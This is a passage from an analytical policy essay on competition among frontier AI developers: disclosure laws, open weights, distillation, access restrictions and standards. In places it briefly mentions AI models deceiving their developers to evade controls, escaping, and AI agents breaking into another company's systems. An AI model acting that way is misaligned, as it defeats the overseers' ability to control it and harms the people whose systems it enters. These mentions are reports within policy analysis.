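The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because information serves a different purpose in each. In the first, a state uses it to judge whether a gamble could win the race, and nobody can respond to the gamble. In the second, a firm uses it to see whether its rival has broken a pattern of restraint, and the rival has less reason to break the pattern because the firm could respond. Telling two developers that they are level could therefore do harm if they have no understanding about speed and a small lead would settle the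 contest. Letting them keep watching each other is more likely to help once each has said that it will slow down if the other does. This suggests that developers should agree on restraint before they share information about their progress.

Both papers also assume that the competitors know how dangerous the technology is. If the firms in the example believe the hazard is 0.5% a month when it is really 1.5%, they will race even if they can see inside each other's laboratories, though evidence about the danger might stop them.

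### What outsiders can see

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and indices that combine them are the most visible sources of information about capability. They mostly cover released models, so Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail by an average of seven months is weak evidence about what either side is running internally. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, the tests it went through and its known dangers. Rivals can also learn from a release which line of research works, even if the developer keeps its methods secret.

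Some disclosure is now compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before they make a new frontier model available to others, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a system card containing the required information is enough. Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, which must cover their own use of their models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

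The public doesn't see the assessments of risks from developers' internal use of their models, because the California Legislature (2025) removed them from the bill's public disclosures before passing it. Instead, large developers send summaries to a state agency, normally every three months, and the agency keeps them confidential.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works much the same way. The bill that set its revised terms, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It requires a public report only when a developer deploys a model, and giving the model to an outside tester doesn't count as deployment. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in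 California, according to New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that escaped without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer in this way would probably not qualify.

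European law relies more on regulators. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The developer may learn this before training ends.

| Channel | Who receives the information | What it reveals about unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and capability indices | Everyone | Usually nothing, unless the developer gives testers early access |
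| System cards and transparency reports | Everyone | Little, since they appear at release |
| Published safety frameworks | Everyone | How the developer says it manages internal use, but not what its models can do |
| Summaries of internal risk assessments | State agencies in California and New York | Catastrophic risks that the developer has assessed |
| Incident reports | The same agencies; the public gets anonymised annual summaries | Serious failures, including failures during internal use |
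| Notification under the AI Act | The European Commission | That a large model exists or is on its way |
| Whistleblowers | Authorities, and sometimes the press | Whatever an employee knows and dares to report |

Whistleblowers are the least predictable source of information and could reveal the most. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that SB 53 protects them, but that legislators removed contractors from its coverage. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final RAISE Act omits whistleblower protection.

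These laws do little to help rivals learn sooner what a developer has. That may be prudent if developers are closely matched and have no agreement, but a pacing agreement would need its own means of verification. The laws do more to show how careful a developer is. New York forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, although it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A rival has somewhat more reason to believe a safety promise when breaking it in secret is illegal.

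### Belief in the race

Competitors act on what they believe about one another, so anyone who changes those beliefs can change the race without changing the supply of chips or talent. The most influential belief in American AI policy is that the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted this belief.

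In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete with it. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI cited the Chinese threat when they asked for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

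Companies have cited the AI race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the race calls for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, but that doesn't make it false. The publication Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, previously funded two of the research organisations that influenced the Biden administration's China policy.

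Chinese policy documents give only weak support to the idea of a race to AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI, and it hasn't pooled the country's computing power to build it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money to spend on it than their American rivals.

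Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, object to calling AI competition a race. Military and commercial competition in AI can continue indefinitely, unlike the space race, which had a finish line on the Moon. Knowledge also spreads between competitors, so when a leader speeds up, its followers often do too. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, such as those in extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft, but attribute these to manufacturing skill and capital, which are harder to copy than software.

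Their argument shows that victory would probably be temporary, but competitors can race without a final prize. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model compete forever for a stream of profits, and they still race when the hazard is low.

The belief can also help create the race. When one country invests because it fears a rival, the rival takes the investment as proof of hostile intent and invests more. Transformer reports that the White House's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, came out during a conference in Shanghai in 2025. A Chinese participant there said the plan made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

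The missile gap of the late 1950s is the best-known case of a race based on a false belief. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up competing. The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

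Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had proved a real lead, since a state that knows it is hopelessly behind has less reason to take risks. But the Soviet Union had no such lead, and learning this didn't stop the American build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965. By then it had other reasons to build them, and presumably factories, budgets and plans that were hard to reverse. A false belief about Chinese AI could likewise have effects that outlast it, so it is valuable to check such claims early.

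People who think the race is real reply that Chinese plans describe only what Beijing wants now. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the Communist Party to take AGI seriously once it sees what the technology can do. Chinese companies are already working hard to keep up. Anthropic says that three of them used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation. Those who think the race is real also argue that a short lead could become a long one if AI begins to improve itself. Arbel and Tokson answer that the supply of chips and electricity would limit this self-improvement, and that a follower would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves.

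That answer doesn't deal with what a leader could do in the meantime. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win permanently only by disabling or subjugating its rival, which they consider monstrous. But each side fears the other might attempt this. Amodei warns that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and a government can't dismiss that possibility just because Chinese planning documents don't mention it.

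The case for hurrying depends more on the assumption that the winner will control what it builds. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, compares AI developers to cities dragging wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. She argues that people can race even when racing isn't in their own interest. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, takes the opposite view of military AI, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully share human goals. Much of the dispute over whether there is a race is therefore about how dangerous AI is, which better intelligence about China can't settle.

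## Sharing and withholding models and methods

A developer with a new model can publish a paper on how it was made, release the weights, sell access or keep everything secret. The choice affects what the developer's rivals gain.

When a developer publishes a paper, other developers learn which approach works and can skip some failed experiments, but they still need chips, data and staff to use it. When it releases a model's weights, others can build on the finished model without paying for the initial training. They usually don't get the full details of how the model was made, because few developers also publish their training data and code, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains. A developer that sells access instead shares only the model's answers, and it can monitor customers, refuse some of them and repair its safeguards.

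| Choice | Leader's advantage | Follower's costs | Who can misuse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a paper | Shrinks as rivals adopt the method | Fewer failed experiments, but the follower still pays for training | Organisations that can train a model themselves |
| Release the weights | Mostly ends for that model, although a firm with more chips can still serve more users | The follower skips the initial training | Anyone with the hardware |
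| Sell access | Lasts, unless customers copy abilities from the answers | Somewhat lower if the follower trains on the answers | Customers who get past the safeguards |
| Keep everything secret | Lasts longest | Almost unchanged, apart from leaks and departing staff | The developer's own staff, and thieves |

A developer can stop selling access to a model at any time, but it can't take back a method that rivals have read or a model that people have downloaded. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore describes the open release of a dangerous model as a persistent and irreversible risk.

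### How openness can tighten a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom uses "openness" mostly to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights. He expects it to do good in the short run, because many people can use the same idea at little extra cost. The effect over several years is less clear. Developers would duplicate less of one another's work, but a firm that can't keep its discoveries to itself may spend less on research. Bostrom's best guess is that a developer that chooses to be more open speeds up progress, while a rule that forces openness on everyone could speed it up or slow it down.

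His main concern is the final stage of the race. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more developers will be close to the front. Suppose making a finished system safe takes six more months. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work and still come first. With a one-month lead, it will fall behind any rival that skips the work, and a large group of close rivals probably includes at least one that is willing to. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

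Openness has some safety advantages. Bostrom argues that developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its capability, because they get more objective feedback on capability. Outsiders who examine the system can correct this bias. He therefore supports openness about safety techniques and a project's goals, but is more doubtful about openness in science and code. He also expects early openness to do less harm, since methods published long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway.

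In Gan's model, full and instant publication removes the reason to race because no laboratory can ever get ahead. This appears to contradict Bostrom, but one of his developers can still gain a great deal by finishing first. Real publication is closer to Bostrom's case because it narrows the gap between rivals without removing the reward for finishing first.

Bostrom also describes a weaker form of Gan's mechanism. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. But an open developer can't persuade its rivals that they will share in those benefits if it can easily abandon openness later, as several developers have since done.

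### Giving models away to compete

A firm can also profit from giving a model away. Bostrom's example is a software company that gives away its program to sell technical support. Economists call such products complements, because a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models and also rents out the computing power that companies need to run the models. Meta earns its money from advertising, and Mark Zuckerberg pointed out that selling access to models was not its business when it published its Llama models. The releases cost Meta little revenue and put downward pressure on OpenAI's and Google's prices. A developer that is behind has even less to lose, because it has few paying customers.

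These motives can disappear when a firm's position changes. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Epoch AI lists the company's Muse Spark model of April 2026 as available only through an API, the interface through which developers sell access. Meta released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights that August, so it still shares some models but has become more selective.

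Chinese developers' behaviour is mixed too. In May 2026, Anthropic said they seemed to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models proprietary. Alibaba had offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API that spring, but Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2.6 three weeks later. Since then, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 have made open models a more serious commercial threat. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that both models can do many of the programming tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. By contrast, they say, nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work.

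One open release can help several followers at once. The newsletter *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* gives a second-hand explanation for why so many Chinese laboratories keep up. DeepSeek is said to supply a strong base model, and the others close the remaining gap with further training. If this is right, a decision by DeepSeek to stop publishing would raise costs for much of the Chinese industry.

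The US government has encouraged open models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which argued that they could become global standards and left the decision to release them with developers. Its restrictions have mostly applied to closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a new voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but so far doesn't cover open ones. This has a practical reason, since officials can ask a company to delay a product but can do little about Chinese weights that are already on computers around the world. Banning the use of those weights would mainly affect people who obey the law, including those who defend computer networks. The result is still odd, because closed models receive more scrutiny even though their developers can monitor and withdraw them, which nobody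 can do with open models once they are released.

### How far behind open models are

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open and closed models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From January to May 2026, the best open model was on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed model. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months in October 2025, but the scores are too uncertain for a one-month change to mean much.

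Open models may be further behind than these scores suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. But private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

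Several groups have also measured the lag in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

| Estimate | Area | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | About 5.7 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

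The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's earlier range was higher, at six to ten months. The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is at the top of AISI's current range. The groups used different tests, so Epoch AI's higher estimate isn't evidence that the gap widened again in the autumn.

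The lag is also a poor guide to who can afford to run these models, because the largest open models need expensive servers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, and that figure is more relevant to a criminal working from home.

### Training on a rival's answers

A developer that keeps its weights secret can still lose some of its advantage through distillation. In the classic method, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" gives to every possible next word. If the teacher gives "doctor" 70%, "nurse" 20% and "surgeon" 10%, the student learns how the teacher ranks the alternatives as well as its first choice. Training adjusts the student to reduce

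−Σ p × log q,

where p is the teacher's probability for each word and q is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Customers of a closed model usually see only the words it outputs, not the probabilities it assigned to other words, so each answer is less useful for training a student model. They can compensate by collecting more answers, requesting full worked solutions or having the closed model grade the student's attempts.

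In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through the 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier. Anthropic describes these campaigns as attacks that illicitly extract American innovations. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month.

Critics replied that American developers had trained on books and websites without permission, and that training on a stronger model's answers is common. DeepSeek had already responded to an earlier accusation from OpenAI in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025. The company denied deliberately copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but accepted that the web pages in its training data might contain text written by OpenAI's models. This makes deliberate copying harder to establish, because a model can resemble a rival's even if its developer never deliberately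 collected the rival's answers.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much ability passed between the companies. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, all 16 million would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But the later stages of training use far less data, and Bengio and colleagues' example of a model refined with 1,000 answers shows that a small, well-chosen set can matter. The count also comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check.

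Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's data also suggest that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, though Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored less than two points lower. Distillation could explain part of this reduction in compute, but so could published research and half a year of better methods.

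A direct test would be to train the same base model twice, once with the American answers and once without, and compare the results. No such test of the disputed models appears to be public. It is reasonable to believe that large-scale copying took place and saved the copiers some work, but without a public test, nobody outside these companies can say whether it saved weeks or many months.

### Choosing who may use a model

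Developers can also influence the race by choosing their customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid distillation in their terms of service, and Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China. In September 2025, Anthropic also began to refuse companies anywhere that were more than half owned by people or firms from unsupported countries such as China, so a Chinese company can't simply sign up through a subsidiary in Singapore. But a customer can use a proxy server to hide its location and open new accounts when the developer closes old ones, as the blog post *The AI Loophole* points out. Such rules therefore make copying harder and slower, but don't stop it.

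Developers can use the same power against domestic competitors. Cursor makes a popular programming tool that relies partly on other companies' models. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, bought Cursor. OpenAI then announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cutoff. A supplier has obvious reasons not to support a rival or let the rival study its model's answers. But other start-ups can also see from the decision that selling themselves to one developer can mean losing access to the others' models. This makes open models more attractive, since nobody can withdraw weights that a company has already downloaded.

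A developer can also restrict a dangerous capability to selected users. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. According to Anthropic, it helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. AISI estimates that defenders with access to the best closed models have a head start of roughly four to seven months before open models with similar cyber skills appear.

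Defenders may have less time than that. Firefox's developers publish fixes in its source code before users receive the update, and each fix reveals where the weakness was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with an open model can therefore exploit weaknesses without matching Mythos Preview's ability to find them. Restricted access helps most if the software's makers can also deliver updates quickly.

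Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. A hospital outside a programme like Glasswing might still benefit from an open model if it had staff who could use it.

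Rivals can learn that a capability exists even when access to it is restricted. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Mythos Preview to a machine gun facing people still sharpening swords. A rival that sees the model this way may hurry to build its own version, so a programme meant to give defenders more time could also speed up the race.

### Trading technology for restraint

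A leader could instead offer its knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models such a bargain and takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

In the model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for AI research. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. The first state to pass an unknown threshold gains transformative AI, which benefits it permanently and harms the other. Ordinary discoveries along the way are also valuable. A state gets the full benefit of a discovery that it alone has, and the two states split the benefit equally if both have it.

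Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes. While the agreement holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first and need not fear accidents caused by the laggard. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets a growing supply of tested technology without paying for research.

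A bargain in which the leader shares its discoveries and the laggard stops racing works only if both prefer it to racing. A laggard that is close behind has a good chance of winning and won't stop, while a leader that is far ahead has little fear of losing and may prefer to keep its discoveries to itself. When ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and the stakes of arriving first are high, the bargain may therefore work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

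The size of the gap matters less when ordinary discoveries are worth very little or a great deal. A laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything if they are worth little, while no gap prevents a race if they are worth a great deal. Frontier AI may be an example of the second case, since developers already earn tens of billions of dollars from AI models that fall well short of the threshold. This is only a guess, though, because nobody has measured the theoretical model's quantities for real countries.

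Paying a laggard to stop its research would be less reliable than sharing technology with it. If the leader paid in instalments, its lead would grow until the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and continue its research. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the agreement.

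The bargain can work without perfect monitoring because the leader can tolerate a little secret research. Stafford and Trager argue that hiring and purchases would probably reveal a large secret programme. That may be optimistic for AI, since smuggled chips have been hard to trace.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging but imperfect. Of roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons, nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think that civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons, but alliances also protected many countries. Critics worry that the assistance spread knowledge useful for weapons.

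This problem could be worse for AI, because a method for training a better medical model may also improve a military one. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) study transfers of such dual-use technology in a model where countries divide their resources between production and arms. The AI bargain leaves out that choice and involves only two states. A third developer outside the agreement could keep racing, and the leader would then have given away technology without securing its lead.

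To try such a bargain, a government or developer would need to offer something the laggard couldn't otherwise get. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share all its research up to a certain date. Open releases that trail the frontier by only a few months reduce the value of that offer, unless the agreement also includes methods and data that developers don't publish.

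## Technical standards and audits

Stafford and Trager's bargain works only if two rivals accept it, but a technical standard can change how rivals behave without any agreement between them. A standard specifies how a product or process must work, or how to test it. Committees of engineers write most standards, and firms can usually ignore them until someone with power over the firms' sales refers to them. A legislature can accept compliance as evidence that a firm has obeyed the law. Hospitals, banks and government departments can demand compliance in their contracts, insurers can refuse cover without it, and courts can use it to judge whether a firm took reasonable care.

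In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. But under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds a violation through its own review has a defence if it substantially complied with that framework. A Chinese standard has more force, although it is formally only a recommendation. It tells developers to put at least 1,000 test questions to a chatbot and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. Some of the questions check whether the chatbot avoids content the state forbids. Regulators refer to the standard when they decide whether to register a chatbot for public use, so a developer that ignores it may have no Chinese customers.

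Safety minimums set the least a firm must do on safety. They can make a race less intense because they remove the advantage of skipping that work. Interoperability standards let products from different firms work together. They probably intensify a race because they make it easier for customers to switch suppliers, so a follower can compete for customers who already rely on the leader's product.

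### When testing becomes the profitable choice

In a hypothetical market, two developers compete for customers who will spend €100 million. Thorough testing costs a developer €10 million and delays its launch. If both test or neither does, they split the market equally. If only one tests, the other launches first and wins 70% of sales. A developer that skips testing can expect to lose €15 million to accidents and repairs.

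Now suppose that customers who account for €30 million of the spending will buy only from developers certified as having tested their products.

| What the developers do | Profit without the certificate rule | Profit with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | €40m each | €40m each |
| Only one tests | €20m for the one that tests, €55m for the other | €41m for the one that tests, €34m for the other |
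| Neither tests | €35m each | €20m each |

Without the rule, each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and earn €35 million each, although each would earn €40 million if both tested. The rule makes testing the more profitable choice, whatever the rival does. The careful customers make up less than a third of the market, but they change how both developers treat the other customers.

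The rule works only if careful customers account for enough of total spending. If their share is below about 13%, neither developer tests. Between 13% and 21%, one developer tests and sells to the careful customers, while the other skips testing and sells to everyone else. Above 21%, both developers test.

Testing that costs €10 million takes a fifth of the revenue of a developer that earns €50 million, but a firm with €8 million of sales can't afford it. A minimum standard with large fixed costs therefore protects big firms from small competitors, unless it exempts small firms or has lower requirements for them.

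A minimum standard leaves developers free to race in other ways, so Gan expects that safety audits alone will not end the race.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, depends heavily on standards. It bans some uses of AI outright and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. The wording is often vague; for instance, providers must reduce the risks of these high-risk systems to an "acceptable" level, but the law doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The law leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers.

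Harmonised standards can in practice be the only way for a company to prove compliance, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter that opened an inquiry in September 2025. In theory, a company can prove compliance some other way. Private organisations write the standards, but the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that they "form part of EU law".

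In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to prepare the standards, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records the delays that followed. The committee missed its first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August. By December it had a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments on each draft, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's main trade union confederation. The first harmonised standard, which covers how AI providers manage quality, appeared in October 2026, while the committee was still working on the rest.

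The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI because the standards companies needed to follow did not exist. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that systems already in use by then will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption works against the law's safety purpose by giving companies a reason to launch before the deadline.

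The private committee drafting the standards had to get many national delegations to agree on subjects that product standards had never covered, such as bias and fundamental rights. That task could easily explain the delay without any bad faith, although a firm that disliked the law could gain from slow drafting because it postponed the law.

### The code for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules mostly concern particular uses of AI, while the race is mainly about general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. The Act has separate rules for these models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them. Companies have instead used a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from industry, researchers and campaigners.

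The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. It asks developers to state in advance which risks they consider unacceptable, test for those risks, in most cases with outside evaluators, and report serious incidents.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on that first list.

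The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other developers must show by other means that they obey the law and may have to answer more questions. Signing is therefore voluntary but makes it easier to show compliance, though it does not bring the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

The Commission's powers to enforce the law behind the code took effect for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order changes or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The arrangement is somewhat odd, because a voluntary code guides compliance with rules that the Commission can already enforce, while the first formal standard supports duties that companies don't yet have.

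### Do European rules spread?

Supporters of the Act hoped it would have influence beyond Europe through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. A company that wants European customers may follow EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and other governments may copy the rules.

Frontier models seem well suited to the first route. Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so the tests for dangerous capabilities that a developer runs to satisfy the Commission also cover the model it sells in the United States. Some evidence supports the second route too. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts additional duties on "high-impact" systems, and Brazil's Senate approved a bill with similar risk categories in December 2024. These similarities don't prove that either country copied the EU,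 since governments often have the same concerns.

The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. A company can avoid European rules by keeping a product out of Europe. Meta's licences for the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models that can process images excluded people and companies based in the EU. American federal policy has also moved the other way. *White House Executive Order* (Payne, 2025) describes a December 2025 order that seeks a "minimally burdensome" national framework and sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Europe's postponement makes its Act a less attractive model for others.

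Companies have also influenced the EU. The code asks for a safety framework, a kind of document Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing in 2023. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. If firms outside Europe follow such frameworks, it is hard to say that the EU caused them to.

Rules can also spread through equipment. *Diffuse and Democratize*, a student essay (Masoud, 2026), summarises an argument by the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz about a "Beijing effect", in which many developing countries want Chinese telecoms and cloud systems and increasingly imitate China's approach to controlling data. These countries often have their own reasons, such as building up local industry, so Chinese pressure alone does not explain this.

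### Standards from agencies, committees and firms

| Standard | Who controls it | What it covers | Why firms follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | How to meet the AI Act's duties | Presumption of legal compliance |
| NIST's AI risk framework | A US government agency | How an organisation finds and manages risks | Some contracts and state laws refer to it |
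| China's generative AI security standard | A national committee | Training data and chatbot answers | Regulators use it when registering chatbots |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | How a company organises its AI work | Customers ask for the certificate |
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic at first, now a foundation | How models connect to tools and data | Products without it work with fewer tools |

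NIST can't fine anyone, so it depends on others to put its work into effect. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and in 2026 it started work on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. China's programme is more centralised. In 2024 its government set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026, and it can make a recommended standard a condition of market entry by using it in registration.

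ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how companies should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and check their own procedures. An outside body can certify that a company follows the standard, and Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The standard gives little guidance on how much danger from a model is acceptable, so two companies with the same certificate could make very different decisions about the same test result.

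Firms can also set standards without a standards committee. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to databases, calendars and other software. Before that, a software company had to write a separate connection for each AI product. OpenAI adopted its rival's protocol in March 2025, and Google followed within weeks. In December 2025, Anthropic transferred the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, which manages many shared software projects.

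Anthropic gained tools that work with its models through the Model Context Protocol, but its competitors did too, because a connection that a software company writes for Claude can also serve a model from OpenAI or DeepSeek. The protocol therefore weakens the leading developer's hold on customers. It also makes agents more useful, which pushes development towards them. A protocol made by a firm can become the default long before an official committee finishes its first draft, and this one spread before its designers had dealt with an important safety problem. The first version had no standard method for checking who was allowed to connect, and the designers added one in March 2025.

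### Audits and who pays for them

Certification does little to encourage testing if developers can get a certificate without it. Suppose that in the earlier example a lenient auditor sells a certificate for €1 million. A developer that skips the tests can now launch first and sell to the careful customers too. Against a rival that tests, it earns €54 million instead of the €40 million it would earn by testing, so it still gains by skipping the tests despite the rule.

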